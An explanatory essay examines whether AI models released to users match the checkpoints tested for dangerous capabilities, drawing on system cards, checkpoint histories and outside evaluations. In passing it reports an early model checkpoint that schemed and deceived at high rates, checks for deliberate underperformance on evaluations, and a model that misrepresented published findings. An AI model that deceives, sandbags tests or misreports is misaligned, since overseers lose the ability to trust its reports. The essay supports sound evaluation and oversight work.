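# Establishing that a released AI model is the version that was tested for dangerous capabilities

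## How a trained model becomes a released product

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. Training sets the weights. Before release, the companies that build the most capable models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. The developer publishes the results and describes its safeguards in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release largely because of its skill at cyberattack, is more than 240 pages long.

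Training produces many versions of a model, and testing takes time, so a test reported in a system card may have run on a different version from the one the developer released. Readers tend to assume that the results describe the model they can use, but this needs checking.

### One model, many checkpoints

Most developers keep the details of training private, but the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published the full training history of six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 375 billion weights and went through three phases, each starting from the weights the previous one had produced.

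In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of text and code. This took 450,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights slightly. Mid-training continued this training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, including longer documents and records of software agents performing tasks. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "mid-training" has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

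Post-training turned the resulting base model into an assistant and agent. The team used reinforcement learning to train five expert models from the last mid-training checkpoint. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcome, and training favours whatever scored well. One expert specialised in search, one in office work, one in using tools, one in scientific reasoning, and one in following instructions and admitting when it didn't know something. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with a long round of training on worked examples.

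A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point during training. The K2 Team's software saved one about every 250 steps, or some 1,800 over the flagship's pretraining, mainly so that the team could resume a run after a hardware fault or return to an earlier point if training went badly. The software later deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. In the first part of pretraining, the team rewound the flagship's run 29 times, once by more than 4,000 steps, and discarded the training in between. Mid-training started from the averaged weights of four checkpoints. A step number can be ambiguous because the count restarted halfway through pretraining and a rewound run passes the same number twice with different weights.

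Developers of closed models also branch off versions for testing. Post-training normally teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and when a model refuses a virology question, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered. A developer can make a "helpful-only" version by leaving refusal training out of a branch or by training an existing checkpoint to stop refusing. Either way, its weights are closely related to the release weights but have been trained differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals lowered scores on some biology tests, which is the usual reason for using a helpful-only version. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and thought that some faults of scientific judgement might be worse in it than in the release version.

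Towards the end of training, the developer picks a release candidate. Anthropic tests several checkpoints, which it calls "snapshots", during training and then judges the risk from both the "production release candidate" and the trend across the snapshots that led up to it. If the candidate passes, its weights become the release weights. The developer copies them to many servers, often in a more compact number format, adds other software, and opens an endpoint, the network address through which users reach the model.

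### Why testing starts before training ends

A developer could finish training, freeze the weights and only then begin to test, but the finished model would sit idle for weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. The K2 flagship's whole post-training took 13.3 days of running time, not counting pauses between stages. On that schedule, outside testers who wanted four weeks without delaying the release might have had to start before post-training did. Post-training at the largest companies may well take longer, which gives testers more time but also leaves more training to come after their test.

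Outside testers often get much less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems but usually lack the time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. They also concede that the model may change so much during a longer window that the tested version is too different from the one the developer deploys. Unless the developer delays the release, outside testers can either examine nearly final weights in a hurry or examine earlier ones carefully.

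Trials with people are slow for a different reason. Somebody has to recruit specialists beforehand, and independent experts have to grade the work afterwards. The sessions themselves can be short. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on a later Anthropic system card, cites an exercise that gave specialists 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. An organiser who waits for the final weights cannot start the sessions until training stops. In the human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1, participants generally worked with an earlier helpful-only checkpoint.

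Developers have their own reasons to test early. One is that their staff use new models long before the public does. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review, and published the system card six weeks later. Developers also use test results to guide further training. When the K2 Team evaluated its merged model, it found weaknesses such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software and designed the last round of training to fix them, so the version it tested was not the one it released.

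### What can change while the weights stay fixed

Once training is over, several other things still affect what a model can do for a user.

Changing the number format is a borderline case. It involves no training, but rounding replaces the original weights with nearby numbers, so a compressed copy does not have strictly the same weights. The K2 flagship takes up 706 gibibytes at 16 bits per weight, while two compressed versions, which store most of the weights at 8 and 4 bits, take up 364 and 214. The loss in accuracy is usually small. On the average of three short benchmarks, the flagship's 8-bit version matched the original and the 4-bit version fell by 0.7 points, though one 4-bit build of the much smaller 3.7-billion-weight model lost 6.9 points on a broader set. *K2-Horizon* cautions that short tests do not establish accuracy on very long inputs.

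Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers, can substantially change the model's test scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 80.9 percent at maximum effort and 53.2 percent at medium.

The system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of the user's text. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its claude.ai system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Tools extend what a model can do, and the same tool can help one model more than another. When Anthropic gave models a file-based memory for a card game, it improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times more than the older Claude Opus 4.8's. A tester therefore cannot correct for a missing tool by adding a fixed number of points to a model's score.

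Safety classifiers are separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them. They can also lower scores on harmless work. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench between Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights. The effect is more serious in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because testing a model with classifiers in place understates what someone who bypasses them could obtain.

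### Four links in one claim

The statement "the released model was tested" joins four separate claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The reported result came from a particular checkpoint. This fails when the published number belongs to another version or to a faulty test. In September 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. A single table can also mix versions: the K2 Team notes that two scores for each of two smaller models come from later checkpoints, which implies that the rest do not.

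2. That checkpoint is the release weights, or is close enough to them. This fails when training after the test adds something that matters. The K2 flagship scored 46.1 percent on Terminal-Bench just after the merge and 70.2 percent at release, so a tester who stopped at the merged model would have missed about a third of the final score.

3. The endpoint runs the release weights. This fails when a user's request goes to a different model or to a heavily compressed copy. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside testers whose tasks switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through, after a safeguard had flagged them. A separate log recorded the switch and the response did not, so a tester who read only the responses would have credited one model with another's work.

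4. The endpoint goes on running them. This fails when the weights behind a familiar name change after the tests. Developers update models in service as a matter of course: on October 7, 2026, OpenAI published a new card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two models that it had already documented under those names. An update with no new card and no new tests would leave the old results attached to a model that nobody had evaluated.

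None of these failures requires dishonesty. A mislabelled file, a late round of training or a routine software update is enough.

### Weight identity and capability equivalence

The second claim in the list can be true in two ways, which require different evidence. Weight identity means that the tested version's weights are identical to the release weights. Capability equivalence means that two versions differ in capability by less than a stated margin, even if their weights are different.

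Suppose a developer runs checkpoint A many times through 100 network-intrusion tasks, and it succeeds in 42 percent of attempts. The developer then post-trains A for three more days to shorten its answers, and releases the result as checkpoint B. Nearly every weight in B differs slightly from its counterpart in A, so the two do not meet the condition of weight identity. The developer then runs B through the same tasks, and it succeeds in 43 percent of attempts. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true difference is between −1 and +3 percentage points. If the developer had set an equivalence margin of 5 points in advance, A and B are equivalent on this test. The result does not show whether they are equivalent on virology, where the extra training might have had a different effect.

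Now suppose that customers get B with better tools than the testers used, and that it succeeds in 60 percent of attempts. The 43 percent from the second test is then a poor guide to what customers can do, even though the weights are identical. A test result carries over to the product only when both the weights and the settings, including the tools, match.

Whether two versions of a model are identical is a yes-or-no question that someone can settle by comparing their files (in practice, short values computed from them), without knowing what the model can do. Equivalence is a matter of degree, and it holds for a particular test, under particular settings, within a chosen margin. Establishing it requires either testing both versions or making a good argument about the training that separates them.

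Developers' safety policies set capability levels at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, separates the evaluations for "High" biological capability from those for "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that the company responded with stronger protections against misuse, stricter isolation and encryption of its checkpoints. Deciding whether a released model falls below a threshold relies on evidence from the version that was tested. If the weights and settings are identical, the tested score also applies to the release. If the weights differ, the developer needs a margin, *δ*, for how far the release's score could exceed the tested score, *s*. A finding that the release falls below the threshold, *T*, then holds only if *s* + *δ* < *T*.

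The acceptable difference between the tested and released versions therefore depends on the test result. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. A drop of 0.02 between versions could bring the first score below that threshold, but not the second. This would have mattered little here, because Anthropic already applied the safeguards meant for models that could help with known biological weapons. It was harder to judge whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, and no single score is enough to decide that. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's answer to the same question for the next model, but complained that the company had not made clear what higher number would have changed it. Without such a number, outsiders cannot say how much difference between two versions is too much, so it is safer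 to ask for identical weights.

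## What system cards say about the version that was tested

### The o1 card

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, with a system card in which the model often scored below o1-preview, the early version released that September. The industry analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the weights too far or cut the model's thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, gave a simpler explanation: the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, and the released model was better.

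According to Roon, the earlier checkpoint was worse at following instructions, which lowered its scores on the preparedness evaluations (OpenAI's name for its dangerous-capability evaluations). When another user asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card, Roon answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards. Roon added that the evaluations are meant more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to show off what it can do.

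A weaker checkpoint is a poor choice for ruling out a dangerous capability, because that requires an estimate of the most the released model can do, and the checkpoint's score gives only a lower bound. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out more capability. Mowshowitz objected that a safety decision needs an upper bound.

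OpenAI rated o1's risk as medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and as low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Mowshowitz thought that o1 might deserve a medium rating in more areas but would have been surprised by a high one. He was more worried that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a high-risk model as medium.

Some outside evidence also suggested that even a modest round of post-training can affect an agent's score. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, found that o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. But it estimated that about 70 percent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. More post-training might remove some failures of that kind by improving instruction-following.

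The card as first published did not make clear which version produced each result. Mowshowitz had drafted a full review before he noticed the problem. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which results came from the full o1 or from o1 pro, OpenAI's stronger variant, and two days later he had received no substantive reply. He presumed that METR had tested the final model because its result was strong.

OpenAI answered part of the question in a later edition of the card, which lists two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". The company used the near-final one for the preparedness evaluations and for external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave or help with something harmful. The card puts METR's work under external red teaming, so Mowshowitz's guess was probably wrong.

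OpenAI justified relying on the earlier results by saying that the two checkpoints shared a base model and that the post-training between them had brought only incremental improvements in following formats and instructions. Roon had used the same improvements to explain why the earlier scores were too low. Such improvements can change scores without changing a risk rating, but readers need scores from both checkpoints to check whether that happened here.

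OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, published the following month, is clearer about which version was tested. Red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and all other tests used the launched one. OpenAI again described the later training as small and incremental and judged that the earlier findings remained valid, but readers can at least tell that the automated dangerous-capability results came from the model that users received.

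### The *Financial Times* report

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing, from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then developed further. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

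That reply is hard to assess without knowing whether OpenAI meant that the checkpoints had nearly identical weights or nearly identical capabilities. It also fits poorly with Roon's account of o1, in which the near-final version differed enough from the release to explain why the near-final version did worse than an older model on some tests.

The newspaper's sources raised a second problem, which may be more serious. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with specially trained versions of its models. By giving a model extra training in a subject such as virology, a tester can estimate how much harm a determined misuser could do with it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In the o3-mini card, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after such training but gave no corresponding result for newer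 models. The specially trained versions differ from the release weights on purpose, and a developer that ran every test on the exact release weights could still miss capabilities that further training would bring out. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such training, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly.

### Wording in later cards

Other developers use their own wording. xAI changed its wording between its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Anthropic uses a general rule with exceptions for particular tests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage containing one of these exceptions, for the model of that name.

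| Model | Date | Wording on the tested version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, from OpenAI | January 2025 | "All other evaluations are on the final model" | Everything except red teaming and two human persuasion tests |
| Grok 4 Fast, from xAI | September 2025 | "a near-final release checkpoint" | All evaluations in the card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Mowshowitz | February 2026 | "two partially-trained snapshots", the final one and a helpful-only one | Transcripts of dangerous-capability evaluations, checked for deliberate underperformance |
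| Grok 4.20, from xAI | April 2026 | "the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated" | xAI's own results |
| Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic | 2026 | "the helpful-only version of Opus 5" | A test of running influence campaigns |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic | September 2026 | "final snapshots", unless otherwise specified | The default for the whole card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic | September 2026 | "the earlier helpful-only version" | Several biology scores |

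The Grok 4 Fast wording applies to every result, from refusals to knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so none of the results is certain to come from the released weights. xAI does not describe the later training, whereas OpenAI briefly described that stage for o1 and o3-mini. The document also has errors elsewhere. A passage on how xAI trained the model refers to "Grok 4 Code", and xAI says in one place that it implemented an instruction to be honest and in another that the deployed system prompt contains no such instruction. This contradiction matters because adding the instruction lowered the rate of dishonest answers on a standard test from 0.47 to 0.21.

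The wording in the Grok 4.20 card is much better because it refers to the checkpoint that users have. xAI wrote the card after the model was public, so it knew which checkpoint it had deployed. For dangerous capabilities, however, xAI adds that it measured performance "before safeguards are implemented". The card also gives refusal training, which changes the weights, as an example of a safeguard. If xAI tested the model before that training, the dangerous-capability scores came from a different checkpoint than the one it released. The scores came from the released checkpoint if xAI only switched off input filters and removed safety instructions from the prompt.

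The wording fits both readings, and the scores are high enough for the difference to matter. Grok 4.20 solved 53 percent of the hacking challenges in CyBench, up from 43 percent for Grok 4. It also scored 0.54 on a test of practical virology, where the human baseline is 0.22. A version trained to refuse might have declined some of those questions, while a version from before that training would have lacked whatever else xAI taught the model afterwards. The card for Grok 4 Fast is similarly ambiguous, because xAI writes that it "removed" safeguards for the same kind of test but doesn't describe how.

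Even if a released model has the same weights as the tested one, people may use it in a setup for which the developer reports no test results. Users can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but xAI reports dangerous-capability results only for the single agent. Readers can't tell from these results whether several agents working together are better at hacking.

The Opus 4.6 passage is a rare example of a developer disclosing how many versions it may test. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations to look for signs that the model was hiding its abilities. The transcripts came from four versions: two from partway through training, the final one, and a helpful-only one. Unless a card links each published score to one of those versions, readers cannot tell whether the score is the released model's, the best of the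 four, or that of a variant no customer can use.

### The Claude Mythos 5.1 card

The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and more specific about tested versions than most, but it is inconsistent. Near the front, Anthropic says that evaluations come from the final checkpoints unless it specifies otherwise. In the summary of its findings on catastrophic risk, it omits the exception and writes, "All the evaluations in this section were run on the final snapshot". Two pages later, it writes that "several scores shown on these tasks are derived from the earlier helpful-only version".

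The summary contains no test results, so "this section" presumably means the whole chapter on catastrophic risk, which would make the sentence wrong. The later passage is more credible because Anthropic explains that it made the exception after refusals had lowered the scores, and it mentions the helpful-only version again when describing the human-run tests and when drawing its conclusions. A reader who stopped at the summary would have the wrong idea about some of the tests most relevant to biological weapons.

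Readers can work out more about which version was tested for some tests than for others. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

Anthropic states that it ran the automated tests for CB-2 on the final version of Mythos 5.1, so they are the clearest case of results that apply to the release weights. In one test, the model received RNA sequences with measured scores, predicted the scores of others, and then designed new sequences. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people since 2018. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of that group in design and the 90th in prediction. In the other test, it predicted which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. With no training data or specialised tools, it did better than a basic application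 of a model built for proteins.

It is harder to tell which version of the model was used in the automated tests for CB-1. The four headline results are 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, 0.58 on a virology test with images, and one pathogen out of ten on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. "Several" of the scores come from the earlier helpful-only version, but Anthropic does not mark which. The 0.81 could be the release model's score after some refusals or an unfinished model's score without them. The difference matters for comparing the next model with this one.

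Anthropic writes that participants in the tests with people "generally" used an "earlier (but representative)" helpful-only version. The card gives no training step or date for this version, and no scores to show that it was representative. The version lacked both the released model's refusal training and days or weeks of its other training, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of these two differences.

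This affects how to read the experts' verdicts. Biologists who had worked with both models rated Mythos 5.1 the same as Mythos 5 or worse. Two of the chemistry experts rated the models equal, and a third gave Mythos 5.1 a zero. But Anthropic saw modest gains on the evaluations as a whole. Higher test scores may no longer mean better help for experts, which would be an important finding, or the experts may have had an unfinished version. The card doesn't include enough information to tell which.

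The uncertainty matters most for CB-2. Anthropic regards its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold because of weaknesses that people noticed while working with it. The model had few original ideas, accepted weak plans too readily, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and confidently gave figures that turned out to be guesses. So the tests on the release weights mostly showed strength, while much of the evidence of weakness came from the earlier helpful-only version. If the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version, as Anthropic suspects, the human trials understated what the release can do, which could lead Anthropic to wrongly place it below the threshold.

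Anthropic acknowledges that the mismatch modestly lowers its confidence and says it is working to fix this in future tests. It also writes that similar weaknesses are easy to observe in the release version. It restricted the model's help with dual-use biology more than the CB-1 rating alone called for. That is a reasonable response, and the conclusion may well be right. But the argument depends on the claim that the release version has similar weaknesses, and Anthropic gives no count, rating or example to support it. A few of the same experts could have provided one by working with the final weights for a day or two.

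Testing a helpful-only version can also err on the side of caution. In the test of running influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1's helpful-only version scored within the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the targets are simulated people. Anthropic had found Opus 5's helpful-only version well below the level needed to run such a campaign alone. The fully trained Opus 5 continued to refuse, so the helpful-only result shows what someone might obtain by defeating those refusals.

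In the cybersecurity chapter, Anthropic reports results for Mythos 5.1 "with safeguards off, via the API" (the interface through which software sends requests to a model). The card uses "safeguards" in more than one sense. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive ones in another. It also reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Most likely, Anthropic switched off the separate safety classifiers and left the trained refusals in place, so under the default rule the cyber results belong to the final checkpoint.

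Fable 5.1, the version of the same model for general use, has no cyber capability scores of its own. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently across the cyber capability tests, and most interfaces send flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore refers readers to the Opus 4.8 card. That card is a fair guide for an ordinary customer, but the Mythos 5.1 results are the relevant ones for an attacker who gets past the classifiers.

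The judgement on whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research is the least clearly tied to a specific version. Anthropic's most important evidence is that its staff used the model extensively before release and did not find it close to replacing them. A company may well use several checkpoints under one name in the weeks before release, and Anthropic does not specify which its researchers were using when they formed that view.

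Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the next pair of models, released on November 9, again share one underlying model. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the opening section of the new card and those of earlier cards. That section of the Mythos 5.1 card contains the default rule about final checkpoints, so the rule probably still applies.

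### What outside testers received

Outside testers often work with earlier versions than the developer's own staff do. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it internally or to the public. Anthropic explained in the card that the checkpoint had been too willing to follow harmful system prompts, a fault it had since largely corrected. Apollo's finding was a valuable warning, but it concerned weights that never reached customers. The tested version of Opus 4 looked more prone to harmful behavior than the release, whereas the tested version of o1 looked less capable than the release. Results from an earlier version can therefore overstate or understate the risk of the released model, depending on whether the test measures what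 a model can do or what it tends to do.

For Grok 4.20, xAI gave outside evaluators an "early snapshot". Some tested its refusals, focusing on catastrophic risks, and some looked for deception and scheming. The card omits the evaluators' names and results. Developers often keep adjusting refusals late in training, and xAI describes training them in two rounds, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. If the outside evaluators had a checkpoint from before the second round, they tested refusal behaviour that xAI later changed.

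Anthropic writes that it gives outside evaluators "different iterations" of a model, with harmlessness training, without it, or both. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR had API access for ten business days, half the period in the EU's Code of Practice, and could see the model's reasoning. METR tested the model on an open-ended research task, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. Mythos 5.1 generally did better than public models. It did particularly well in the training contest but was below expert level on the other two tests. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

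METR's statement doesn't identify the checkpoint it tested. The model's name appears in square brackets throughout, which usually means an editor has replaced the original words, so METR may have known the model by a codename, which can cover many checkpoints. Anthropic says the testing took place before deployment, and the card is dated September 1, so METR's ten days must have begun by about August 18. If training continued after that date, METR started on an earlier version, though Anthropic may have swapped the model partway through. Anthropic's sentence about using the final checkpoint for "all the evaluations in this section" is weak evidence that METR tested that checkpoint. METR's statement is in the same chapter, but Anthropic's sentence is wrong about the biology evaluations.

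METR said its assessment drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It also used a source it could not disclose, which gave it more confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies. The result is best treated as an expert opinion on a model that Anthropic supplied and described.

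None of these accounts describes a way for a tester to confirm which version it had. With API access, a tester can judge how capable the model is and notice if it suddenly becomes much better or worse. But the tester cannot see the weights, and the developer can give the endpoint any name. After release, the tester could repeat its tests on the public model and compare the results. A small difference could easily be chance, and a large one would show that something had changed but not whether the cause was the weights, the system prompt or the classifiers.

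Even companies with full access to their models sometimes mix up versions. A day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) removed a quotation attributed to that model because it had come from Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. The consequences were trivial, and Anthropic listed both corrections openly. But Anthropic's staff could check which model had produced the quotation, which an outside tester with only API access generally can't do.

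### Updated models and inherited results

A developer that updates a model often repeats some tests and relies on earlier results for the rest. In its card for Grok 4 Fast, xAI reported new scores for biology, chemistry and hacking tasks, but wrote that its assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks were unchanged from Grok 4. xAI argued that Grok 4 Fast was less capable than Grok 4 in the dual-use areas it had tested. That makes reusing the earlier assessments plausible, but the card contains no new test of the model for radiological or nuclear risks.

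Anthropic likewise did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. It also reserves the right to skip slow methods, such as trials with people, for models that do not advance the frontier. Both choices are sensible, because a test that every new model passes reveals little, and repeating every human trial for every minor release would take up the time of scarce experts. However, readers must then follow the reasoning across several documents. For Mythos 5.1, the argument about overall risk starts from a report that covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026, and the card lists what has changed since.

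Comparing scores across cards is also difficult because the older model's score may have changed. OpenAI notes in the o3-mini card that its figures for models already in service, such as GPT-4o, come from their latest versions, so "GPT-4o" in that card may have different weights from "GPT-4o" in an earlier one. The test itself can also change. When Anthropic updated its virology test with images to suit newer models, Opus 5 went from leading Mythos 5 (0.59 against 0.56) to trailing it (0.55 against 0.59). Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, but someone who compared an old score with a new one might have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the model.

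Updates under an unchanged name are harder to follow. OpenAI warned in the o3-mini card that performance in production might vary with "system updates, final parameters, system prompt, and other factors". This warning is accurate, but it does not specify how much may change before the published results stop applying. An update card, like the one OpenAI published for its October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, is the natural place for a developer to list which dangerous-capability evaluations it reran and which results it carried over. Without such a list, even the best current wording goes out of date. "The final deployed checkpoint" identifies the weights in use when the developer publishes the card, but users can no longer access those weights after the next update.

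## How much capability changes between checkpoints

OpenAI described the training between o1's tested checkpoint and its release as incremental, but readers could not check this by comparing scores for the two versions. Several developers of open models have published scores for successive checkpoints, in some cases after every stage of post-training. These models are much weaker than those that prompt dangerous-capability evaluations, so the exact numbers don't apply to the stronger models. The scores still suggest what late training changes, how fast, and in which direction.

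### New ability and hidden ability

A model's score can rise between checkpoints because training gave it a new ability, or because it now makes better use of an ability it already had, for instance by putting its answer where the grader looks for it. The difference matters for safety testing because someone determined to misuse the model can often bring out hidden ability with better prompts or a little extra training. A more thorough test of the earlier checkpoint could have found an ability that late training only uncovered, but not one that late training added.

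Repeated attempts help to distinguish greater reliability from new ability. If a model's average score rises but the share of problems it solves at least once in eight attempts does not, it has mostly become more reliable. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports both figures for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as it learned to imitate a better-informed copy of itself. After 50 steps, its average on four mathematics contests had risen from 34.0 to 35.9 percent, and the share solved at least once had risen from 59.2 to 61.7 percent. The second gain is about three problems out of 120, too few to show whether the model had gained new ability. The checkpoint at step 200 was weaker, with both figures below their starting values.

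Reinforcement learning can add new abilities to a model and uncover ones it already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested training with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Across 32 runs on an OLMo 2 model, scores moved up or down by an average of 12.6 points when the training inputs were formatted like the task, and by 1.1 points with another type of input. Random rewards can't teach a model new facts or methods, so most of that movement probably came from changes in how the model used what it already knew. Some of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning may have the same cause.

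Training in instruction following often uncovers ability, and tool use is a good example. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports scores after each post-training stage of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The smaller model's score on a tool-use test rose from 32.2 to 39.8 percent during reinforcement learning, although the team had left out tool-use tasks because its tool servers were too slow. The score rose to 52.9 percent in the next stage, preference training, which taught the models to favour answers that a judge rated highly, on prompts covering subjects such as chat, code and mathematics.

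Xu and colleagues note that tool-use scores depend on whether the test software recognises the format of the model's calls. A model that follows instructions more closely will make fewer formatting errors, so the 20-point gain may largely reflect skill that the model had already learned from worked examples. The late changes to o1 were of the same kind. Such changes can be a small step in training and still change scores a lot.

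Refusal training, by contrast, hides ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical, unwritten knowledge needed for biological work. Astra scored 63.3 percent, below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raises the score to 90.0 percent. The model's real ability lies between these two scores, and a checkpoint from before refusal training could easily have scored above the warning level with much the same knowledge.

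Merging models changes scores without any new training. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, averaged the weights of two mid-training runs of its 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics tests, while the merged model scored 69.7. Averaging probably cancels some of the random differences between runs, and it is hard to say whether the result counts as new ability. A tester who had examined both runs thoroughly would still have underestimated the merged model by about three points. Ai2 then trained the model to handle long documents, and its mathematics score fell to 61.4 while its coding score stayed at 39.7.

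### Three more weeks of reinforcement learning

Ai2 also provides the best public measurement of the effect of extending a training run. In November 2025, it released Olmo 3 Think 32B, which reasons at length before answering, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It then continued the run on the same data to step 2,300, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to its announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025). Ai2 released the result in December as Olmo 3.1.

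To measure how much scores vary between repeated runs on the same weights, Ai2 ran each test three times on 14 models and averaged the standard deviations. The last column of the table gives this average where Ai2 listed one. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is about 1.4 times as large.

| Test | Step 750 | Step 2,300 | Change | Spread of repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
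| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | +20.5 | – |
| Safety (Ai2's own group of tests) | 68.8 | 83.6 | +14.8 | – |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 | – |
| IFEval (simple instructions) | 89.0 | 93.8 | +4.8 | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 | +4.1 | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 76.8 | 80.6 | +3.8 | 0.54 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.5 | 83.3 | −0.2 | 0.29 |
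| PopQA (obscure facts) | 31.9 | 30.9 | −1.0 | 0.16 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.1 | 56.7 | −1.4 | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 74.2 | 69.1 | −5.1 | 1.24 |

The gains in logic and mathematics are several times larger than the noise, and so is the loss in chat. The GPQA result could easily be chance, but the smaller drop on PopQA probably isn't, because scores on that test hardly vary between repeats. A fixed rule such as "ignore anything under two points" would therefore dismiss what is probably a real change on PopQA, and might count a chance difference as real on a noisier test.

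Ai2's descriptions differ slightly from its scores. The announcement mentions stronger coding, although none of the three coding scores moved by more than 0.3 points. The technical report describes most other benchmarks as largely unchanged apart from the drop in chat, but its table shows the safety score rising by almost 15 points. Ai2 hid nothing, since it published all the numbers, but these differences suggest caution about how a developer describes late training when the numbers are missing.

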